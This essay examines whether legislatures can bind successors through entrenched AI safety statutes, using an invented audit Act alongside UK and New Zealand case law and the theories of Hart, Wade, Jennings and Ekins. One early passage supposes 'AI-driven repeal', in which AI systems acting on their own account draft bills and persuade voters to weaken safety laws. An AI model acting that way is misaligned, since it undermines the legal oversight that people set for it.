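# Whether legislatures can bind their successors through entrenched AI safety statutes

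## What is legislative entrenchment, and can a statute forbid its own repeal?

Legislative entrenchment is the practice of making a law harder to repeal or amend than the same legislature's ordinary laws. For instance, a parliament might pass a statute with a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it. Courts in the United Kingdom and the United States hold that one legislature cannot bind the next in this way. However, some Commonwealth courts have enforced special lawmaking procedures, and some scholars think the British and American rule has no good foundation. This centuries-old dispute now extends to laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because their supporters may expect strong pressure for repeal from the regulated industry and perhaps, in time, from AI systems.

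Every lawmaking body has default rules about how many members must be present, how often they vote on a proposal, and which office-holders must approve it. Barber (2016), in *Why entrench?*, defines entrenchment as a departure from those defaults that makes some area of law harder to change. Politicians are also said, more loosely, to "entrench" themselves when they rig electoral rules against challengers, a sense that Posner and Vermeule (2002) set aside at the outset of *Legislative Entrenchment*. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, add that political actors can protect a policy without any formal rule about repeal. Only formal entrenchment raises the question of whether a statute can forbid its own repeal.

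### How statutes change

A bill becomes an ordinary statute when the legislature passes it, usually by a simple majority in each chamber, and the head of state or governor approves it. In some US states, voters can also enact a law directly at the ballot, which is called an initiative statute. Changing a statute requires another statute. A bill in the US Congress can add words to an existing law, strike words out, or replace them (Congressional Research Service, 2008), and striking out a provision repeals it. When a later statute explicitly repeals or overrides an earlier one, lawyers call it express repeal.

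Legislatures also change old law without mentioning it, which is called implied repeal. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, imagines an Act that gives women a right to equal pay, followed years later by an Act under which male firefighters earn more than female ones. A UK court would apply the later Act and treat the earlier one as repealed where the two conflict. UK courts make an exception for a small class of constitutional statutes, which Parliament can override only in express or very clear words.

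Implied repeal follows from the last-in-time rule, under which the later of two conflicting statutes from the same legislature prevails. Posner and Vermeule describe the rule as a corollary of the ban on entrenchment. If the later statute always prevails, no wording in the earlier one can protect it from repeal.

The rule applies only when the two statutes cannot be reconciled, and American courts try hard to reconcile them. They presume against implied repeal, according to *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"*, an article on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation. An older statute may even prevail if it is more specific. GAO, the audit office of Congress, applied the presumption in its *Federal Judges V* decision (1996). Congress had barred pay rises for federal judges except where it specifically authorised them, and a later Act changed the method for calculating automatic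 yearly rises. GAO concluded that the bar had survived because nothing in the later Act showed a clear intention to remove it.

An AI safety law would get the same modest benefit from the presumption. A vaguely worded later statute might fail to displace the law, and the Congressional Research Service warns that even the stock phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" leaves open which provisions Congress meant. But the presumption would not stop a legislature from repealing the law by name.

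Lawmakers might want more protection than that for an AI safety law because its costs fall at once on a few wealthy developers, who have good reason to lobby against it, while its benefit may be an accident that never happens, which no voter would notice. A legislature that expects AI systems to advise its successors, draft their bills and persuade their voters may also fear AI-driven repeal, meaning the repeal or weakening of a law largely through the work of AI systems, whether they act on their own account or for those who deploy them. But rules written for today's models may fit later ones badly, and making those rules harder to repeal would prolong any mistake.

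### The example Act

An invented statute, the example Act, makes the legal questions easier to compare. It reads in full:

> Section 1. The developer of any of the most capable AI models must have the model audited by an independent, publicly funded auditor.
>
> Section 2. No Act may repeal or amend section 1 unless two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber approve it.
>
> Section 3. The requirement in section 2 also applies to any Act that repeals or amends section 2 or this section.

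Section 1 contains all of the policy. Sections 2 and 3 are entrenching clauses, which govern how a later legislature may repeal the statute. Their wording does not depend on the policy in section 1. The two-thirds vote is a supermajority, a required share of votes larger than a simple majority. The Act has double entrenchment because section 3 protects both section 2 and itself. Without section 3, it would have only single entrenchment.

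If the Act passed with 52 per cent of the vote in each chamber, repealing it would take a larger share of the vote than passing it did. New Zealand's House of Representatives prevents this through its standing orders, which require any entrenchment proposal to win the same percentage of votes that it would require for a later repeal (Oakley 2024, *Does Content Count?*).

The example Act entrenches a procedure, so later legislatures can adopt any AI policy if two-thirds agree. A legislature can also try to entrench the policy itself. Posner and Vermeule give two American cases: Congress "perpetually dedicated" certain land in Washington as Rock Creek Park, and Ohio "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. An equivalent clause in the example Act would forbid repeal forever, regardless of the vote.

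Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises Barber's classification of procedures by whether they require a particular form of words, extra time, or the agreement of more people, inside or outside the legislature. Commonwealth lawyers call a rule of this general type a manner-and-form requirement. Rewriting section 2 of the example Act shows how much the choice of procedure matters to a later majority too small to reach two-thirds.

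| Device | What section 2 would provide | What a bare majority could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | No Act may ever repeal section 1 | Nothing |
| Supermajority | Repeal needs two-thirds of each chamber | Nothing, until it wins over more members |
| Referendum | Repeal needs the approval of the voters | Pass a repeal and campaign for it |
| Delay | The legislature must pass the repeal twice, a year apart | Repeal, if the majority lasts the year |
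| Form of words | The repealing Act must state that it overrides section 1 | Repeal at once, but openly |

Delay makes sense if the danger is that a legislature will act in a panic, and a required form of words makes sense if the danger is that lawmakers will forget what they are giving up. Canada's Bill of Rights of 1960 uses the second device. If Parliament wants a law to depart from the Bill, it must declare in that law that the law operates notwithstanding the Bill. Neither device would stop a majority that has made up its mind and can wait.

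The difference between forbidding repeal and regulating it can be small in practice. H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a statute that fixed a minimum wage for engineers and provided that no bill on engineers' pay would take effect unless the Engineers' Union confirmed it. Parliament could still formally legislate about the wage, but the engineers would be about as safe as if Parliament had fixed it for ever. A version of the example Act that required a 99 per cent vote for repeal, or the consent of a named group of safety researchers, would raise the same doubt.

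### The two-step repeal

Without section 3, section 2 would protect section 1, but nothing would protect section 2. A majority of 51 per cent could pass one Act repealing section 2, which would remove the two-thirds requirement, and another repealing section 1 the same day. A single Act may even be enough. Posner and Vermeule observe that a later statute squarely inconsistent with the protected policy might impliedly repeal the entrenching clause too.

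A drafter could add a clause to protect section 2, but a simple majority could repeal that clause too, so it would need another to protect it, and so on without end. Section 3 avoids this regress by also protecting itself, through its last three words, "or this section". Anyone who wants to remove section 1 by stages must begin with section 2 or section 3, and section 3 requires a two-thirds majority to remove either. Ordinary language can refer to itself without difficulty, so the regress is a drafting problem.

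New Mexico's constitution contains a real example of the unguarded clause. Suber recounts in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* that section 5 of the constitution's article on amendments allows only a constitutional convention to change section 1 of the same article, but no provision expressly protects section 5. In 1969 the state's attorney general, James Maloney, concluded that an ordinary amendment could not alter section 1. In 1970 he concluded that an ordinary amendment could repeal section 5, which is the first step of a two-step repeal. The repeal of section 5 went to voters in 1965, 1970 and 1971 and failed each time. Maloney's opinions are weak authority because they are not judgments and other opinions from the same office reached different conclusions, but they show that a senior law officer accepted that an entrenching clause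 without protection of its own is open to ordinary repeal.

British judges have reasoned the other way. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons, in certain circumstances, make law without the consent of the House of Lords, but not to extend the life of a Parliament. In *Jackson* (2005) the judges considered whether the Commons could use this procedure first to delete that exception and then to prolong its own term. Three of them, Lords Nicholls, Hope and Carswell, thought it could not. Lord Nicholls thought the exception implicitly barred "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one".

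Oakley argues that the same implication may protect section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993. That section requires a 75 per cent vote of the House, or a referendum, to change six provisions about elections, but it does not protect itself. The politicians who devised the scheme in 1956 deliberately chose this approach, known as single entrenchment, to avoid a court case if a future Parliament overturned the scheme. As Oakley acknowledges, the analogy with *Jackson* is imperfect. The 1911 Act created an additional, easier route to legislation, and closing it for one purpose left the ordinary route through both Houses untouched. New Zealand has only one route, and a court that read an implied bar into section 268 would be narrowing it.

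The disagreement suggests that the clause's wording may not decide the matter. David Strauss, a constitutional scholar, raised this possibility with Posner and Vermeule, who record it in a footnote. On his account, section 3 is either unnecessary or useless. Every legal system has a rule of recognition, Hart's name for the basic rule by which officials identify valid law. If that rule gives effect to entrenched statutes, it may do so even for a statute that doesn't mention itself, and the two-step repeal then plainly breaks the rules. If the rule doesn't give effect to entrenched statutes, adding a reference to the statute itself changes nothing.

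Posner and Vermeule decline to choose between the two accounts, since either one blocks the two-step repeal and so defeats the claim that entrenchment is conceptually impossible. The difference matters more to a drafter, because Posner and Vermeule's argument from self-reference assumes that judges enforce earlier statutes as fully as later ones, and a court that follows the last-in-time rule refuses to do that. Section 3 closes a gap in the text but cannot give the text authority over a later Act. Strauss probably goes slightly too far in calling self-reference unnecessary in a system that accepts entrenchment, because officials there may still read clauses literally, as Maloney did. A careful drafter would therefore include section 3 but not rely on it.

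### Two kinds of sovereignty

Hart used the English doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty as an example of what a legal system's basic rule might provide. Under that doctrine, Parliament can make or unmake any law, and no court can set its Acts aside. Hart disagreed with earlier theorists who, influenced by the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, wrote as if logic required every sovereign legislature to be free at every moment from its own past statutes. He argued that the idea of a legislature with unlimited power can be read in two ways.

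Under continuing sovereignty, every Parliament has the same full powers, so none can leave its successors with less. Under self-embracing sovereignty, Parliament can limit its own powers irrevocably, but only once on any given matter, because the power is then gone. Parliament's power therefore has a limit under both conceptions, though at a different point. Hart compared the two to rival conceptions of an omnipotent God: one who remains all-powerful at every moment and so cannot reduce his own power, and one who can destroy his omnipotence for the future.

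In a system of continuing sovereignty, sections 2 and 3 of the example Act never have legal force, however well they are drafted, and a 51 per cent vote can validly repeal the Act. In a self-embracing system, the Act is binding, and the legislature that passed it permanently loses some of its power over AI policy.

For Hart, which kind of sovereignty a country's legislature has depends on the rule its officials in fact accept, and reasoning from the word "sovereign" can't settle it. He thought it was clear that the British Parliament of his day could not protect its statutes from repeal. He thought it was unclear whether Parliament could change how it legislates on a particular topic, for example by requiring a joint sitting of both Houses or a plebiscite. Such a statute may redefine "Parliament" for that topic and transfer the power to legislate on it to the new body, rather than bind Parliament.

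Hart built the argument in steps. Perhaps Parliament could abolish the House of Lords. Perhaps, as the constitutional writer A. V. Dicey had asserted, it could even end its own existence, in which case it could presumably first transfer its powers to another body (Hart suggested the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government). If it could give away all its powers, then arguably it could give away some of them, or require the Engineers' Union's consent to laws on engineers' pay. Hart expected each step to win less agreement than the one before, and thought none was plainly right or wrong. A court would one day have to choose, and its choice would become part of the basic rule. The two-thirds requirement in the example Act falls somewhere among these steps. It gives no outside body a role, but it takes the power to repeal section 1 away from the majority that holds power over everything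 else.

### Evasion without repeal

Suppose a legal system does accept sections 2 and 3, and 55 per cent of the legislature wants the audits to stop. It does not need to amend the Act. It can pass a separate statute that defines "the most capable AI models" as models larger than any yet built. It can leave the auditor out of the annual budget. It can order the responsible officials to spend their time on online fraud and ignore missing audits. Or it can use a clause in a law on defence contracts to exempt every firm selling to the government from all audit duties. Each of these needs only a simple majority, and none changes the text of sections 1 to 3.

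Posner and Vermeule discuss how a later legislature might evade an entrenched statute without repealing it, using the example of a law against bicycles in the park. A hostile legislature could rename all two-wheelers built after 1900 "shmicycles", direct the park police to concentrate on littering, give a property-tax discount to anyone fined for cycling, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". They reply that other areas of law have the same problem. Courts already decide whether a state law is in real conflict with a federal one and so is displaced by it (preemption), whether a statute breaches the constitution in substance while respecting its wording, and whether a transaction is an attempt to dodge a tax. In each case, an interpreter must ask whether an act that differs in form is close enough in purpose or effect to the forbidden one. If the possibility of evasion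 showed that entrenched statutes cannot bind, it would show the same of constitutions.

This answers the charge of impossibility, but it is a much weaker guide to how well section 1 would survive, and how much weaker depends on the method of evasion. The redefinition and the defence exemption are legal texts, so a judge can compare them with section 1 and see that they permit what it forbids. If the budget simply omits money for audits, there is no such text to compare. To find a breach, the judge would have to work out how much auditing section 1 requires, what that costs, and whether a court may order a legislature to spend the money. It is even harder to show that slack enforcement is a breach, because officials everywhere must choose which breaches to pursue.

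The comparison with constitutions and tax law also assumes a superior law and a capable enforcer. A judge who strikes down an evasion of the constitution accepts that the constitution outranks the statute. The example Act and the defence exemption are both ordinary statutes, and a judge using the usual techniques to reconcile them might well apply the exemption because it is later and more specific. Tax law has a revenue authority with the staff and the motive to pursue avoidance. The example Act would most naturally rely on the auditor, whose budget may be cut first.

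A drafter could extend section 2 to cover any Act that "reduces the effect of" section 1. That would cover the exemption and the redefinition, but it would also let opponents challenge every annual budget, and most later laws about AI, for lacking a two-thirds majority. A wider clause also makes the protection depend more on somebody's judgement about which reductions count.

### Binding law and judicial enforcement

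Posner and Vermeule argue that a valid entrenching clause binds a later legislature and that a contrary statute is illegal, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce the clause. Legislators can follow a rule because it is law, even if no judge enforces it. A critic who denies this would have to hold, with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that law is only a prediction of what courts will do.

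Hart illustrated the same point with a game in which an official scorer's rulings are final, even when they are wrong. A ruling can be wrong because the scoring rule exists apart from the scorer, who is trying to apply it. In a different game, "scorer's discretion", the only rule would be that the score is whatever the scorer announces. Courts resemble the ordinary scorer, so a court's refusal to enforce section 3 would not by itself prove that section 3 was never law. But Hart added that if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing the same game.

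New Zealand shows the distinction in practice. Oakley traces how the House of Representatives first saw the entrenching clause of 1956 as having only moral and political force, then came to regard itself as legally bound by it, while still holding that parliamentary privilege kept the courts from enforcing it. In 1975 a majority voted to change the rules on electoral districts but fell short of 75 per cent, and the Speaker ruled that the amendment had failed. RNZ, the public broadcaster, reported that a later Speaker, Adrian Rurawhe, told the House he would put a clause altering an entrenched provision to it as a separate question. The New Zealand scholar F. M. Brookfield called the protection that such rulings gave "very modest but nevertheless real". Shiels and Geddis (2019), in *Tracking the Pendulum Swing on Legislative Entrenchment in New Zealand*, call it a perennial topic of debate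 whether a judge would strike down a law that breached an entrenching clause but was let through by the Speaker, and no court had settled the question by the time Oakley wrote.

A presiding officer could protect the example Act in the same way, by declaring that a repeal with 55 per cent support had failed. The audits would then continue without litigation. But this protection depends on the officer's independence, and presiding officers commonly owe their post to a majority of the chamber, possibly the same majority that wants the repeal. If the officer declared the repeal carried and the courts refused to examine how the chamber had voted, the legislature would have broken a binding rule that nobody could enforce.

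## Can the UK Parliament bind a later Parliament?

Under current law, a simple majority at Westminster could almost certainly repeal the example Act with a single sentence naming it. Young finds no case in which a UK court has struck down an Act of Parliament. But the rule that Parliament cannot bind its successors has less legal authority behind it than its confident repetition suggests. Most of the judges who stated the rule were deciding other questions, and in 2005 two senior judges hinted at the opposite, also in passing.

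### The orthodox rule

William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769) were for generations the standard account of English law, wrote that Acts "derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". He reasoned that a sovereign legislature has no superior on earth, and that a Parliament able to bind later ones would be their superior. A century later Dicey gave the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty the form that law students still learn. He accepted that a sovereign could give up its power altogether, but thought it could not restrict that power while keeping it.

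Judges applied the doctrine to a self-protecting clause in two cases about slum clearance. The Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919 fixed how much public authorities had to pay for land they took compulsorily. Under section 7, inconsistent provisions in other Acts "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set lower compensation for slum property. In *Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), the owners claimed the more generous 1919 terms, arguing that the words "shall not have effect" applied to later Acts and so overrode the 1925 terms. The Divisional Court applied the 1925 terms. Mr Justice Avory said that, until a court decided otherwise, he would hold that no Act could effectively stop a future Act from interfering with it.

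The Court of Appeal reached the same result in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934). The owners' counsel conceded that Parliament could expressly repeal the 1919 Act, so the parties disputed only whether a later inconsistent Act could repeal it by implication. Lord Justice Maugham answered that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation". Taken literally, his remark means that Parliament cannot entrench a statute even by the mildest device, requiring a particular form of words, let alone by requiring a two-thirds vote.

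The constitutional lawyer Ian Loveland doubts that the case is such strong authority in *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister* (2022), an article written as an imaginary Supreme Court judgment. Section 7 had the heading "Effect of Act on existing enactments", and nothing in it plainly refers to future Acts. The court could have dismissed the owners' argument as a misreading of the section, so its remarks about what Parliament can never do were unnecessary. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't provide a precedent for the view that Parliament can bind its successors.

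### Wade, Jennings and the source of the rule

William Wade, a Cambridge lawyer, explained in 1955 why no drafting could escape the rule. Suppose Parliament passed the example Act and a later majority of 55 per cent repealed it. To apply section 2 against the repeal, a judge would need a rule that earlier Acts can limit later ones. The example Act can't supply that rule, because its authority over later Acts is what the parties dispute. No other Act can supply it either. Statutes have legal force in Britain because judges obey whatever Parliament has most recently enacted, so a statute meant to change this practice would depend on it. Wade called the practice an "ultimate political fact" that could change only if the courts transferred their obedience to a new rule. He called such a change a revolution in a technical sense, and Loveland remarks that most people might not notice one.

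Ivor Jennings, in *The Law and the Constitution*, treated sovereignty as a legal rule like any other. Courts recognise as law whatever Parliament enacts "in the manner required by law", and since Parliament can change any law, it can change the required manner too. On this view, once the example Act was in force, the manner required for repealing section 1 would include a two-thirds vote. A repeal bill passed with 55 per cent support would therefore not be an Act, just as a bill without royal assent is not.

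Michael Gordon has defended a modern version of Jennings's position, most fully in a 2015 book on parliamentary sovereignty. He regards the power to change the lawmaking process as part of Parliament's sovereignty. Supporters of this theory accept that Parliament cannot limit what its successors enact. They would therefore reject an absolute ban on repealing section 1 but accept a two-thirds requirement, so they need a way to distinguish a procedural requirement from one that in effect bans repeal.

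The Oxford legal scholar Richard Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, thinks the theory misunderstands what an Act of Parliament is. He argues that an Act is a joint decision by the Commons, the Lords and the monarch to change the law, regardless of how an earlier statute defines one. If the two Houses met as a single chamber, contrary to ancient custom, and each declared its assent and the monarch agreed, he says the result would be an Act because the institution with authority to legislate would have acted. By the same reasoning, a later Parliament can always make clear that it is legislating, whatever an earlier one required.

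Ekins still has to explain what counts as the House's assent, since its 650 members can assent only through some voting rule. He answers that the members' own understanding of their joint action is decisive. That answer defeats section 2 as long as MPs believe that a simple majority speaks for the House. But if they came to believe that only a two-thirds majority could speak for it on AI audits, as New Zealand's MPs did about electoral law, his argument would seem to support the entrenchment.

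Ekins also criticises Wade for describing the doctrine as a political fact that the courts control. He argues that officials and citizens have long accepted it as law, and that judges have no special right to abandon it. This is close to Hart's view that a legal system's basic rule is whatever its officials accept. By that test, Wade described British practice correctly, while Jennings described one that British officials could adopt but have not.

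### Constitutional statutes

The European Communities Act 1972 came closest to changing the practice. Section 2(4) provided that any Act "passed or to be passed" would take effect subject to European law. In 1988 Parliament passed the Merchant Shipping Act, which gave priority to British-registered fishing vessels, and Spanish-controlled companies challenged its registration rules as a breach of European law. In *Factortame (No 2)*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, suspended those rules while the dispute continued. Lord Bridge said that Parliament had accepted any limit on its sovereignty voluntarily in 1972. Wade concluded that the Parliament of 1972 had bound the Parliament of 1988 and that his revolution had taken place.

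Ekins argues instead that Parliament meant the 1988 Act to give way if it proved inconsistent with European law, and that the judges carried out that intention. The government had legal advice that the bill was arguably consistent, and had assured MPs that it was. On this reading, an Act that declared itself effective notwithstanding European law would have prevailed. This fits the later history, since Parliament ended the 1972 Act's authority with an ordinary statute in 2018. Young is more cautious, noting that lawyers agree the 1972 Act gave European law priority over later statutes but disagree about how it did so. The threat of enforcement by European institutions may have been part of the explanation, so an entrenching clause with no treaty behind it might not work in the same way.

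*Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002) offered another explanation. Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer, used scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. He argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which permitted them, had impliedly repealed part of the power in the 1972 Act that ministers later used to ban them. Lord Justice Laws found no conflict between the two Acts, which was enough to decide the case. He added that the common law now recognises a class of constitutional statutes that Parliament can't repeal by implication. These are statutes that condition the legal relationship between citizen and state in some "general, overarching manner", or that enlarge or reduce fundamental constitutional rights.

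Laws also said in that judgment that Parliament cannot create this protection itself, because it can neither lay down the manner and form of later legislation nor rule out implied repeal. In his view, judges grant the immunity and decide which statutes deserve it. Loveland objects that the judges in *Factortame* traced the priority of European law to the words of the 1972 Act and drew no distinction between implied and express repeal. But if Laws is right, the effect of a clause declaring the example Act to be a constitutional statute would be uncertain.

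The Supreme Court took up the idea in the *HS2* case (2014), when it rejected a challenge under European environmental law to the government's plans for a high-speed railway. Lords Neuberger and Mance listed the country's constitutional instruments, from Magna Carta to the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, and suggested that the 1972 Act might not have allowed European law to override the fundamental principles in the other instruments. They were discussing conflicts between constitutional statutes, and their reasoning would not stop Parliament from expressly repealing one.

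*Allister* (2023) shows that constitutional status may do little to protect a statute from clear language in a later one. Unionist politicians argued that the Northern Ireland Protocol, the region's trading arrangement after Brexit, breached a promise in the Acts of Union of 1800 that Irish and British subjects would trade on the same footing. The Supreme Court held that the legislation implementing Brexit had made this promise subject to the Protocol, and that it was academic whether the Acts of Union were constitutional statutes, because Parliament had clearly expressed its will. The crucial provision, section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, does not name the Acts of Union. It gives the withdrawal agreement priority over "every enactment", and these general words were clear enough to prevail over the Acts.

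Section 7A can also override later statutes. In 2024 the High Court in Belfast relied on it to disapply parts of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, and the government appealed. Here too the earlier statute implemented a treaty, and Parliament could remove its priority by amending section 7A with a simple majority.

### Jackson and the redefinition of Parliament

The best judicial support for Jennings comes from the House of Lords' decision in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005). The government had used the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 to pass the Hunting Act 2004, which banned fox-hunting, without the consent of the Lords. The Commons had used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 Act, which cut the time the Lords could delay a bill from two years to one. The hunters argued that measures passed in this way were delegated legislation, as Wade had long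 maintained, and that a body with delegated power cannot enlarge it. On their argument, the 1949 Act was invalid, and so was the Hunting Act, which depended on it.

All nine judges rejected the claim. According to the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), Lord Bingham held that the 1911 Act had created a new way of making primary legislation. That was enough to uphold the Hunting Act. But if Parliament could legislate without the Lords, it had apparently redefined itself for some purposes, and two of the judges considered what else it might change.

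Lord Steyn said that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both Houses for particular purposes, and that such a redefinition of Parliament "could not be disregarded". Baroness Hale thought that if Parliament could redefine itself downwards, by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it might also "redefine itself upwards, to require a particular parliamentary majority" or a referendum. She did not decide the question. Lord Steyn's example is almost identical to section 2 of the example Act, and a lawyer defending the Act would probably begin with it.

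Other judges in the same case suggested the opposite. Lord Hope said that not even the most skilful drafter could entrench an Act of Parliament. Lord Bingham said that even if the 1911 Act had contained a clause against its own amendment, the clause could not have bound a later Parliament. None of these remarks was necessary to the decision, so none binds a later court.

The argument that Parliament can make lawmaking harder because it has made it easier also has a problem. The 1911 Act left the ordinary way of legislating open, so a simple majority in both Houses lost nothing, whereas a two-thirds rule would close that way for one subject. Loveland replies that the 1911 Act also made lawmaking harder in one respect, because a bill passed without the Lords must wait out a fixed delay. But that delay applies only to the new route, which a majority that also controls the Lords never has to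 use.

Ekins sees the 1911 Act as an agreement by the Commons, Lords and monarch about how they will act together when they disagree over a bill, not as a redefinition of Parliament. If he is right, Wade, the hunters and the judges who spoke of redefinition were all wrong, and *Jackson* has no bearing on whether Parliament can make repeal harder.

### Two-thirds votes and referendums in UK statutes

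Before 2011 the prime minister could in effect choose the date of an election by asking the monarch to dissolve Parliament. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set five-year terms and allowed an early election if the number of MPs voting for one was at least two-thirds of all seats in the Commons, including vacant ones. In a House of 650 that meant 434 votes. Theresa May won such a vote in April 2017 by 522 to 13, with the opposition's support.

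Boris Johnson could not. He won the vote on each of his three motions in 2019 and still failed each time.

| Date | Measure | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | Motion, 434 votes needed | 298 | 56 | Failed |
| 9 September 2019 | Motion, 434 votes needed | 293 | 46 | Failed |
| 28 October 2019 | Motion, 434 votes needed | 299 | 70 | Failed |
| 29 October 2019 | Bill, simple majority needed | 438 | 20 | Passed |

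The day after the third defeat, the government introduced a short bill fixing an election for 12 December. The bill left the two-thirds clause in place but needed only a simple majority. The Commons passed it that evening, and it became law two days later. Labour, which had abstained the day before, now supported an election because the EU had postponed the Brexit deadline, so the bill received more than the 434 votes that a motion would have needed. In 2022 Parliament repealed the 2011 Act by an ordinary statute and restored the old power of dissolution.

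The two-thirds rule delayed an election by almost two months in the middle of a political crisis, which supports the case for entrenchment. Opponents can reply that the delay lasted only until the government found a majority for a bill. The episode does not test Jennings's theory, because the rule applied to a motion of one House. The 2011 Act did not require a two-thirds majority for an Act that called an election or repealed the rule.

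Referendum requirements have had a similar history. Under the European Union Act 2011, ministers could not ratify certain new EU treaties unless Parliament approved them by Act and voters agreed in a referendum. No treaty triggered the requirement before Parliament repealed it in 2018 as part of Brexit. Young stresses that it restricted the government and left Parliament free to approve a treaty without a referendum by saying so in a statute. She reads the Northern Ireland Act 1998 in much the same way. The Act provides that Northern Ireland will not leave the United Kingdom without the consent of a majority there, but ministers bear the duties that follow from a vote.

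The Scotland Act 1998, as amended in 2016, looks more like a restriction on Parliament. It declares the Scottish Parliament permanent and rules out abolishing it without a referendum in Scotland. Ekins thinks Westminster could still lawfully abolish it, but that doing so without the Scottish people's consent would be unconstitutional. He reads the clause as a serious political commitment that no court would enforce.

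According to Young, no UK statute has ever contained a doubly entrenched requirement for a referendum or a special majority, and no judge has discussed the effect of one. Section 3 of the example Act would therefore be new to British law.

### An imagined judgment for entrenchment

Loveland tries to show how the Supreme Court might nevertheless uphold such a clause. In his scenario, a Conservative government with a Commons majority of 50 faces defeat at the 2024 election and passes an Act to entrench Brexit. Repeal would require a bill with a prescribed title and a single prescribed sentence, the votes of 400 MPs, and two waiting periods of eight weeks. It would then require a referendum in which three-quarters of registered voters took part and 55 per cent of them voted for repeal. The Act also lets the Supreme Court halt a non-compliant bill, and sets aside the Bill of Rights rule that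 keeps courts out of proceedings in Parliament. A new government then introduces a one-line repeal bill with the support of 330 MPs. Boris Johnson, now leader of the opposition, asks the court to stop the bill and wins.

The imaginary judges rely on two real cases, taking *Factortame* to show that Parliament can place at least some restriction on ordinary lawmaking and *Jackson* to show that Parliament can exist in more than one form. If modest entrenchment is possible, they see no legal basis for ruling out a stronger kind. Their only condition is that the statute define the special procedure very precisely, a standard they borrow from an appeal about Queensland's constitution.

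In the story, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, objects that an Act passed by a majority of 50 should not be able to require a majority of at least 150 for its repeal. He also points out that voters had just endorsed repeal in an election. The judges decline to base a legal rule on either objection. They say a court cannot measure whether a referendum is a greater obstacle than a 55 per cent vote, or infer a single instruction from a general election.

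The argument is weakest where it moves from modest to strong entrenchment. If a statute requires a particular form of words for its repeal, a majority can still repeal it by being explicit, whereas a requirement of 400 votes lets a minority block repeal. *Factortame*, even on Wade's reading, did not give a minority that power, so courts can accept a required form of words without having to accept a 400-vote threshold.

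Loveland calls his solution "designedly full of holes" and offers it as material for debate. His judges treat the case as a one-off that depends on the importance of Brexit. They refuse to say whether the government could remove the entrenching clauses by amendment, or whether they would strike down a repeal that had already become law before anyone sued. A defender of the example Act would need favourable answers to both questions. The Act's text does cover amendment, but it names no court, claimant or remedy, and it leaves the Bill of Rights in place. Even Loveland's judges suggest that an entrenching clause might be unenforceable without provisions on these points.

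### Young's "entrenchment effect"

Young looks for protection that Parliament could provide without a constitutional revolution. She describes an "entrenchment effect", in which a principle becomes harder to overturn even though Parliament can still do so by ordinary legislation. Part of the effect is legal. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to interpret all legislation, so far as possible, in line with the European Convention on Human Rights. A later Act is therefore unlikely to remove a right through careless or ambiguous wording.

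The other part is political. If a court can't reconcile an Act with the Convention, it can issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the Act in force but puts pressure on the government to change it. A minister who introduces a bill must state whether it is compatible, and a parliamentary committee checks the bill too. Official figures that Young cites show 46 declarations between October 2000 and the end of 2022. Courts overturned ten on appeal. Parliament or ministers fixed the problem before the declaration in five cases and afterwards in 25, and six were still open.

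That is a strong record for a device with no binding force, but it is partly due to the European Court of Human Rights, where claimants can take their case if the government does nothing. Political pressure is less effective without that recourse. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislatures. Parliament wrote this convention into the Scotland Act in 2016, but the Supreme Court then held that it was still not legally enforceable. Parliament passed several Brexit statutes without the consent of one or more of those legislatures.

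For an AI law, Young's approach would mean replacing sections 2 and 3 of the example Act with more modest clauses. Courts would read later statutes, where possible, as preserving the audits. Any minister proposing to weaken them would have to say so when introducing the bill, and an independent body or a committee would report on the likely effect. A majority could still end the audits, but only openly and after some debate. Young designed the approach for constitutional principles that have been through wide public consultation, and MPs may be less loyal to a technical duty on a few companies.

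Ekins would object even to some of this. He believes that the Human Rights Act already restricts Parliament's freedom too much, and he opposes any convention that Parliament must comply with declarations of incompatibility. In his view, each Parliament should decide for itself on behalf of the people who elected it. He accepts, however, that a Parliament can influence its successors by changing the circumstances in which they act. An audit regime that developers, insurers and foreign regulators had come to rely on would be a legitimate influence of this kind, and repealing it would disrupt their work whatever the statute said about voting.

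### The example Act at Westminster

If 55 per cent of each House voted for an Act that read "The example Act is repealed", a UK court would almost certainly treat the whole example Act as repealed, including sections 2 and 3. *Vauxhall Estates* and *Ellen Street Estates* support that result, as do the remarks of Laws in *Thoburn* and of Bingham and Hope in *Jackson*. The remarks of Steyn and Hale count against it. Young says that nobody knows whether a court would enforce a special majority, which is true in the sense that no court has had to decide. But *Allister* suggests that the present Supreme Court is reluctant to let an old statute prevail over Parliament's clear and recent words. A claimant would also have to prove how many members voted, and courts have long refused to examine proceedings in Parliament.

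The repeal might not need a majority in the Lords, because the Commons could use the Parliament Acts to pass the bill alone after about a year. The 1911 Act applies to "any public Bill" with a few exceptions, and Bingham gave "any" its full meaning. Section 2 would have to displace that procedure as well as the ordinary one.

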